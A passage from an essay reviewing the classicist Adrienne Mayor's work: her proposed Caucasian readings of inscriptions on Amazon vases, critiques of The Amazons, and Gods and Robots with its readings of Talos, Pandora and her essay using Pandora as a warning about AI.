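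| Letters on the vase | Figure or scene | Proposed meaning | Proposed language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khukhospi | Scythian archer | "Battle-Cry" | Abkhazian |
| Pkpupes | Amazons riding into battle | "Worthy of Armor" | Circassian |
| Serague | Amazon or Scythian | "Wearing Dagger or Sword" | Circassian |
| Barkida | Amazon | "Princess" | Indo-Aryan or Iranian, through Circassian |
| Oigme | Amazon | "Don't Fail!" | Ubykh |
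| Keun | Two Amazons with a dog | "Set the dog loose" | Abkhazian |
| Kepes | Amazon | "Hot Flanks" | Circassian |

If the readings are right, they are the earliest written evidence for any Caucasian language. Several of the readings suit the pictures well. Circassians and their neighbors also traditionally use nicknames of this kind. A modern example is "Stuck in the Oven", for somebody who crawled into a cold oven as a child.

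A linguist with several languages to choose from can find a meaning for almost any short string of letters, so the study included a control test. Colarusso received inscriptions from ten vases without Scythians or Amazons, some by the same painters, as if the original project were continuing. His comments included "junk", "nothing recognizable" and "looks like gibberish". The contrast with the first group of inscriptions is the best evidence for the theory.

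The test had weaknesses, though. Vergano (2014), in *Amazon Warriors' Names Revealed Amid "Gibberish" on Ancient Greek Vases*, reported that Colarusso received the words "without explanation", but he knew from the start that they came from vases with people in Scythian costume. One person did all the judging. Even the control group produced a possible match. For the tenth vase, which shows a drinking party with no foreigners, Colarusso called the letters unintelligible "unless drinking and dancing are depicted" and suggested Circassian words for those activities.

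A similar problem affects one of the twelve main vases. On one side, short words seem to mean in Circassian that a warrior stands here with his dog beside him. The other side shows revelers, and the short words there also look Circassian, but their meanings, such as "sitting in it", have nothing to do with the scene. If those matches are accidental, matches beside a Scythian could be too.

The researchers' most dramatic translation comes from a separate vase, made in southern Italy around 400 BC, that shows a scene from a comedy. An actor whom scholars identify as one of Athens's Scythian policemen is about to beat an old man, apparently for theft, and says *noraretteblo*. Colarusso, who had not seen the picture, read this as Circassian for something like "This sneak thief steals from them over there". The translation is an impressive fit for the scene, but it requires a suffix in a position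 where Circassian no longer allows it, and the first "o" has no firm explanation. One letter is damaged, and another scholar has suggested that the word is misspelled Greek.

Mayor, Colarusso and Saunders consider six of the twelve cases strong, five speculative, and the conversation about the dog somewhere in between. They admit that their conclusions "cannot be verified scientifically". Language Hat's *SCYTHIAN WORDS ON ATHENIAN VASES?*, a blog post on an earlier version of the paper, called the idea "an intriguing possibility, if no more than that", which is still a fair verdict. A second specialist working from a mixed set of inscriptions, with no hint about the pictures, could do much to settle the matter.

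### Real women and Greek stories

Hall admired *The Amazons* for its research into the traditions of the Kyrgyz, Azerbaijanis, Circassians and others, and for breaking down the division between western and eastern cultural history. Keith (2016), in *[Review of:] Mayor, Adrienne: The Amazons*, judged it "rich in research but weak in accepted methods of scholarship". Keith objected that Mayor makes unsupported assertions, neglects the context of some sources and treats folklore as fact.

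Mayor's account of the word "Amazon" shows why folklore must be used carefully as historical evidence. One source she proposes is Amezan, a warrior queen in the Nart sagas, the oral epics of the Caucasus. But the Circassians had no written language until modern times, so no early text shows that the queen's name is older than the Greek word, and it could have entered the sagas from Greek. Hall's praise still holds, because stories of armed women across Asia are worth collecting whatever their age, but we cannot learn from a saga alone what Greeks heard on the Black Sea in the eighth century BC.

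A 2015 review of *The Amazons* in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review called for stronger evidence that men and women of the steppes were equals "in love and war". The reviewer also complained that Mayor's archaeology was out of date and omitted current excavations in Russia, Georgia, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Turkey. This complaint is serious because Mayor presents the graves of armed women as indisputable proof.

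In *Review of Adrienne Mayor, The Amazons*, a long draft critique for students, Porter (2018) goes further and argues that Mayor decided the result in advance by defining an Amazon as any warrior woman. On that definition, one armed woman in a steppe grave proves that Amazons existed. But the Greek stories are specifically about a nation of women with a homeland in northern Anatolia, which Porter points out was a country of mountains and villages with no nomads on horseback. Porter overlooks Hall in claiming that scholarly reviewers generally agreed that the book was deeply flawed.

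Hall wrote that after the discoveries on the steppes nobody could ever again call the Amazons imaginary. But David Braund, a historian of the ancient Black Sea, held in a 2025 book that they were wholly mythical, according to the Bryn Mawr review of it, *Amazons* (2026). The review says that, for Braund, their story mattered for its effects on Greek life, as a warning to men that women could be dangerous and should not be mistreated. Braund had earlier compared the search for real Amazons to the search for Homer's Troy, which in his view has not changed how anybody reads the *Iliad*.

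Mayor and Braund are partly answering different questions. The graves are good evidence that some steppe women carried weapons, and the vases show that Greek artists dressed Amazons in steppe clothes. Neither explains why Athenians carved Amazons on the Parthenon along with giants, centaurs and Trojans. The graves and vases also don't show that the first storytellers had heard of such women, since Greeks could have invented female warriors before they encountered the Scythians.

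## Gods and Robots and her views on artificial intelligence

In her books on fossils and Amazons, Mayor looked for something real behind a story, such as a bone in a cliff or a woman's grave with weapons in it. *Gods and Robots* (2018) instead argues that Greeks told stories about artificial beings centuries before anyone could build a self-moving machine, and that these stories contain serious thought about what such beings might do. Fossils cannot confirm this, so the argument depends on poems and vase paintings.

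### Who first imagined robots?

Mayor has lived in Silicon Valley since 2006. She writes in Rorotoko's *Who first imagined robots?*, her introduction to the book, that with robotics and AI all around her she wanted to know "how deep the roots of such endeavors and desires really are". She told Stanford News (2019) that historians usually trace automatons, or self-moving devices, to the Middle Ages, but that myths about them are at least 2,700 years old.

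She also reports that some philosophers of science think ancient people could not have imagined technology beyond what they already had. At a University of Oxford discussion in 2021, she found this hard to believe because inventors must first imagine something that doesn't exist. She does not name the philosophers in either place, and the scholars she argues with by name hold a narrower view. Minsoo Kang, a historian of automatons, called the bronze giant Talos "not a mechanical being but very much a living creature". Mayor disputes this in a passage from the book, quoted in Circo del Herrero's *Quotes from GODS AND ROBOTS by ADRIENNE MAYOR*.

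Mayor's other opponent is the classicist Clara Bosak-Schroeder, whose *The Religious Life of Greek Automata* argues that Greeks first imagined automatons as magical and reinterpreted them as machines only after engineers began building real ones. In the *Iliad*, the blacksmith god Hephaestus makes tripods on golden wheels that roll to the gods' assembly by themselves, but Homer does not explain how. A much later Greek commentator added that Hephaestus clearly "knows mechanics", a science that did not exist in Homer's time. Bosak-Schroeder thinks modern readers make the same mistake when they call the tripods robots.

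Neither Kang nor Bosak-Schroeder denies that early Greeks could imagine a self-moving object. *Acts of Creation*, a favorable review in the Washington Examiner, says that Mayor refutes anyone who thinks the ancients could not have imagined engineered life. Homer's tripods are enough to show that the Greeks could imagine automatons, but it is much harder to show that his audience attributed the tripods' movement to craftsmanship rather than a spell.

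Mayor counts a being as artificial life if it was "made, not born", meaning that somebody manufactured it with tools and materials, as Hephaestus does. Pygmalion's ivory statue doesn't qualify because the goddess of love brings it to life. Mayor calls the making of artificial life *biotechne*, "life through craft". In the book she writes only that the Greeks "might have called" it that, but she told the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast Mindscape that it was a Greek word.

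### Talos

As Mayor tells the story, Hephaestus builds Talos to guard Crete for King Minos. Talos walks around the island three times a day, throws boulders at strange ships, and can heat his bronze body and crush people against it. A single vein carries ichor, the life fluid of the gods, from his head to his foot, where a bolt seals it. When Jason and the Argonauts arrive, the sorceress Medea tells Talos that she can make him immortal if he lets them remove the bolt. He agrees, the ichor runs out, and he dies. Mayor considers Talos a robot because he has inner workings and a power source, and she describes Medea as "kind of like a hacker".

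Medea also links the book to Mayor's earlier work. Medea comes from Colchis, on the Black Sea coast that Mithradates later ruled, and her drugs belong to the same lore as the poisons in *Greek Fire*.

Mayor traces the story to the poet Hesiod, about 700 BC, who she says described both Talos and Pandora as "made, not born". Neither of Hesiod's major poems, the *Theogony* and the *Works and Days*, mentions Talos or contains the phrase. In Mayor's later paper, *Talos, Pandora, and the Trojan Horse as Products of Technology*, the reference to Hesiod for Talos is an unfilled placeholder, "REF".

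The earliest full surviving account is in the *Argonautica* of Apollonius of Rhodes, from the third century BC. Stothard dates the story's origin to about 500 years earlier. Apollonius gives Talos a bronze body but also calls him the last of a race of bronze men who sprang from ash trees, which sounds more like "born" than "made". His Talos has no bolt, only a thin skin over the vein. Medea bewitches him from the ship, and he scrapes his ankle on a rock. The bolt and the promise of immortality come from a handbook of myths attributed to Apollodorus, from the first or second century AD. It gives several versions of Talos's death and two of his origin, one from the bronze race and one from Hephaestus.

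| Detail | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Hephaestus made Talos, who burned people in his embrace | Simonides, about 500 BC, according to later commentators |
| Someone uses a tool on Talos's ankle | Vase paintings, fifth century BC |
| Talos circles Crete and throws rocks at ships | Apollonius |
| Medea promises immortality and pulls out a nail | Apollodorus |
| Hephaestus makes Pandora, and the gods give her gifts | Hesiod |
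| Pandora stands stiffly and smiles | Vase painting, about 460 BC |
| Talos and Pandora are "programmed" | Mayor's modern gloss |

The vases are Mayor's best evidence. On one from Montesarchio in Italy, Jason kneels and works at Talos's ankle with a tool while Medea watches. On a fragment from Athens, Medea holds the tool herself. Both are some two centuries older than Apollonius, so the idea of taking Talos apart with a tool does not depend on late writers who had seen real machines. Bosak-Schroeder, reviewing *Gods and Robots* in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2019), called Talos Mayor's strongest case and accepted that Greeks could have thought of other automatons as mechanical too. But the same Greeks sometimes thought of Hephaestus as a magician. Some people in the fifth century BC evidently pictured a Talos that a tool could disable, but Kang's reading of Talos as a living creature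 also has good support in Apollonius.

Another painter put a tear on the dying giant's cheek. Mayor thinks people felt sorry for a guard who was only doing his job. She compares the giant to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which seems most human while an astronaut is shutting it down.

Mayor's claim that Homer imagined artificial intelligence depends on the golden maidens who help Hephaestus in his workshop. She says they had "all the knowledge of the gods". In Bosak-Schroeder's translation, they have sense, speech and strength, and they "know handiwork from the deathless gods". They are thinking artificial beings, but Homer gives them skills rather than all divine knowledge. Mayor also exaggerates a passage in the *Odyssey* when she says that the Phaeacians' ships had access to "vast data archives and charts". Homer says that the ships know people's thoughts and every city,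 but he does not mention charts.

### Pandora

Hesiod supports Mayor much better on Pandora. In the *Works and Days*, Zeus wants to punish humans because Prometheus stole fire for them. Zeus laughs aloud and orders Hephaestus to make a beautiful young woman. Athena dresses her, Aphrodite makes her desirable, and Hermes gives her a deceitful nature and delivers her to Epimetheus, Prometheus's brother. She opens a jar and scatters misery over the world. Hesiod does not describe her as the innocent girl of the fairy tale, who opens a forbidden box out of curiosity.

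But in Hesiod, Hephaestus makes Pandora from earth mixed with water, as a potter would, rather than forging her in metal. Mayor also says that the jar was Pandora's dowry and that Pandora had no emotions and would never age or die, none of which is in Hesiod. She told Carroll that Hesiod does not describe Pandora as the first woman, and said at Oxford that the story of Pandora having children came from a Roman writer. In the *Theogony*, however, Hesiod says that the whole race of women comes from the woman Hephaestus makes, though he does not name her there.

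If all women descend from Pandora, Hesiod's first audience would have heard a complaint about women at least as much as a tale about an artificial being. When Carroll asked whether the story was a warning about women's wiles, Mayor replied that people could read it that way but that she took it mostly as a story of caution. Hesiod's account gives more support to the reading Carroll suggested.

Greek painters showed Pandora as an object. On a large vase in the British Museum, from about 460 BC, the gods gesture and talk while she stands rigid in the middle, facing the viewer and smiling. Frontal faces and smiles are both rare on vases, and Mayor reasonably thinks the painter was likening her to a statue. She also suggests that the unusual pattern around the rim represents blacksmith's tongs, as a hint that Hephaestus made Pandora. The specialists she consulted saw it as a peculiar version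 of a leaf ornament. A similar border on the vase of the dying Talos gives her idea some support, but nobody has studied whether such borders had meanings.

The gems that show Prometheus making the first human are a problem for the test. Mayor counts more than sixty surviving examples, and on some he uses tools and starts with the skeleton. Bosak-Schroeder asked whether people who saw the human body as a divine construction would have thought of Talos as artificial at all. Someone at Oxford asked Mayor much the same question about Pandora. She answered that philosophers are still considering it, and cited Plato's suggestion that we may be puppets of the gods.

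Emma Gee objected in *Gods and Robots* (2019), a review for Times Higher Education, that most of the book's parallels come from Mayor's own vocabulary. If a writer calls Pandora an "evil fembot" and Talos a "cyborg", they will naturally resemble modern machines. This criticism is fair for the language about hardware and operating systems, some of which Mayor takes from the writer George Zarkadakis, but it does not apply to the tool on the vase or the maidens who can think.

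### Pandora as a warning about AI

Project Syndicate published Mayor's essay "An AI Wake-Up Call From Ancient Greece" on October 15, 2018. The World Economic Forum also published it, as *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI*. *Gods and Robots* came out on November 13. Mayor had only just begun her Berggruen fellowship, so the book almost certainly did not come out of it.

In the essay, Mayor names two groups of people who talk about AI after the brothers Prometheus and Epimetheus. Prometheus, whose name means "foresight", warns his brother not to accept anything from Zeus. Epimetheus, whose name means "hindsight", takes Pandora anyway and understands his mistake too late. Mayor's Epimetheans are optimists such as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who expect to fix problems as they come up. Her Prometheans, who include Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, want to know how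 to control the technology before accepting it.

The labels are memorable, but Prometheus fits them awkwardly. He also gave humans a powerful technology in defiance of the authorities, and humans suffered for it, so an AI developer could just as easily claim him as a model. Pandora is an uncertain parallel too, because she causes exactly the harm Zeus intends. Her story is a good warning against gifts from an enemy, and Mayor does mention hackers, terrorists and tyrants, but it applies less well to a company that means well and loses control of what it has built.

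Mayor also compares the sealed jar to "black box" AI, meaning systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Her prediction that such systems would soon be inscrutable even to their creators has held up well, since developers can still explain only part of how a large model reaches its answers. The comparison to the jar is weaker, because Zeus knew what was in it. Bosak-Schroeder raised a different doubt about black boxes, noting that a driver who can't fix a car assumes a mechanic can, while an ancient listener may have thought that nobody would ever understand how a god's creation worked.

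Mayor says that the Greeks saw hope, the last thing in Pandora's jar, as wishful thinking and another evil "unleashed upon humans". In Hesiod, though, hope stays in the jar when everything else flies out, and scholars have long argued about what that means. At Oxford, the classicist Armand D'Angour agreed that Hesiod probably meant hope as one more evil, but he pointed out that by the fifth century BC some medical writers wrote of hope as a good thing, the hope of gaining complete knowledge of health and disease. In *Prometheus Bound*, Prometheus says that he gave mortals blind hopes so that they would stop foreseeing their doom, and the chorus calls this a great benefit. Mayor was more careful with Carroll than in the essay, telling him that the Greeks never settled whether hope was the best or the worst thing in the jar.

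In her essay, Mayor writes that Hawking, Gates and "the 115 other tech leaders" warned about AI weapons in 2017, and she quotes their line about a Pandora's box that "will be hard to close". The line comes from an open letter to the United Nations signed by 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk. Hawking and Gates did not sign it, though Hawking had signed a similar letter in 2015. The letter was about autonomous weapons, so it is not evidence that its signers distrusted AI in general.

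Mayor then cites recent polls, which she does not name, as showing falling optimism among people who develop AI, and infers that understanding the technology makes people more realistic about it. Later evidence points against this inference and shows that knowing more about AI does not necessarily make people more pessimistic about its benefits. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. A single survey cannot show whether experts had become less optimistic by 2018, and experts may have a professional interest in optimism.

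### Tyrants and their machines

At Oxford, Mayor drew her audience's attention to the rulers who commission or own automatons in the myths. Zeus commissions Pandora, Talos serves King Minos, and Medea's father, also a king, owns a pair of fire-breathing bronze bulls. According to Mayor, the devices that Hephaestus makes for Olympus are harmless, but automatons cause trouble when they come down to earth. Her own paper describes an exception, a throne that Hephaestus built to trap the goddess Hera. She also told Carroll about a papyrus in which Hephaestus makes a lion to guard an Aegean island and puts something inside it to benefit all mankind.

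She finds the same link between technology and tyranny in history, and returns to the war machines and royal patrons of her earlier books. Around 400 BC, Dionysius of Syracuse held a contest for new weapons, which she credits with producing the torsion catapult, a machine powered by twisted cords. She and Carroll had earlier credited a contest held by Philip II of Macedon. Mithradates also kept engineers at his court, and Ptolemy Philadelphus of Alexandria paraded huge automatons to display his wealth.

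Kings had the money for bronze and engineers, so they would appear often in such a list even if technology did not favor tyranny. In *The Ancients' Tech Anxiety* (The New Atlantis, 2019), Charles Rubin thought that Mayor noticed the pattern but hardly investigated it. His own explanation was that tyrants give inventors work because they want to satisfy every desire and are never safe. On Crete, the craftsman Daedalus builds a hollow cow so that the queen can mate with a bull, and then a labyrinth to hold the monster she gives birth to. Rubin added that citizens of free countries also want their desires satisfied and feel threatened, so the myths may apply to them too.

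John Tasioulas, who chaired the Oxford discussion, asked why people imagine robots as merciless. Mayor drew on her work on ancient weapons to answer. Greeks had mixed feelings about archers, who could kill without facing the same risk as their victims, and she sees the same problem with drones. A recent Boston Dynamics video of dancing robots had not reassured her. She thought that makers of threatening technology often present it as friendly, and that people should respond as Prometheus would.

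### Better parallels than robots?

Both commentators at Oxford liked the book but thought it looked for AI in the wrong place. Shadi Bartsch, a classicist at the University of Chicago, said that Talos is a wonder but could not ruin the world, and that Daedalus's wings endanger only their wearers. She pointed instead to a chorus in *Antigone*, where Sophocles describes humans crossing the sea, wearing away the earth with plows and mastering everything except death. The chorus says their skill leads sometimes to good and sometimes to evil. For Bartsch, this is the first sign of fear about technology on a large scale.

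In reply, Mayor praised the choice of Sophocles and discussed war machines in response to the question of mass danger. She could have cited Pandora, who harms everyone, but Bartsch's text is closer to the modern worry because the chorus is about what humans do with their own inventions, whereas Pandora is a god's weapon.

D'Angour thought that people now use "AI" to mean something closer to prediction and problem-solving, and that the ancient equivalent was the oracle at Delphi. People consulted it about the future, trusted it deeply, and often heard what they wanted to hear. Another speaker gave the example of a king who learned that he would destroy a great empire and marched to war, not realizing that the empire was his own. Consulting the oracle resembles asking a chatbot for advice more closely than anything in the Talos story does. But nobody built the oracle, so the comparison does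 not apply to Mayor's subject, which is what makers owe to the things they make and to the people who have to live with those things.

*Slaves and Other "Artificial Intelligences"* (Jacqueline Arthur-Montagne, 2026) offers a more recent alternative. It cites Mayor on the golden maidens and then turns to Roman slaveholders. Calvisius Sabinus, a rich man in one of Seneca's letters, bought slaves who had memorized the Greek poets and had them feed him lines at dinner parties. He claimed to know whatever anyone in his household knew. Mayor does discuss slavery, since Aristotle mentioned the automatons of Hephaestus when he wrote about it. But unlike a myth, the example of Sabinus shows what someone actually did with intelligence he could own.

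Peter Thonemann, in a Wall Street Journal review excerpted in Book Marks' *Gods and Robots*, called the book "absorbing" but thought it read like a magazine article "stretched out far beyond its natural length". He also wrote that many of its myths have little to do with artificial life, and that readers who want a serious examination of the ethics should look elsewhere. Mayor's introduction for Rorotoko, which was not written as a reply to him, makes more modest claims than the essay. She says that the marvels in the myths are not robots or AI in the modern sense, that she is not arguing for a direct influence on modern technology, and that the stories are "good to think with". Thonemann's complaint is still fair, because the book raises questions about free will and control far more often than it works through them.

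In *Roboty pod Olimpem*, an interview with Agnieszka Krzemińska (2026) for the Polish weekly *Polityka*, Mayor cited Sophocles on the good and the harm that human ingenuity can do. She still held that the wish to enhance human abilities and the fears that go with it are timeless, although, she said, many people consider AI and genetic engineering unprecedented. She may well be right about the age of these fears, but it does not show how dangerous the new machines are.
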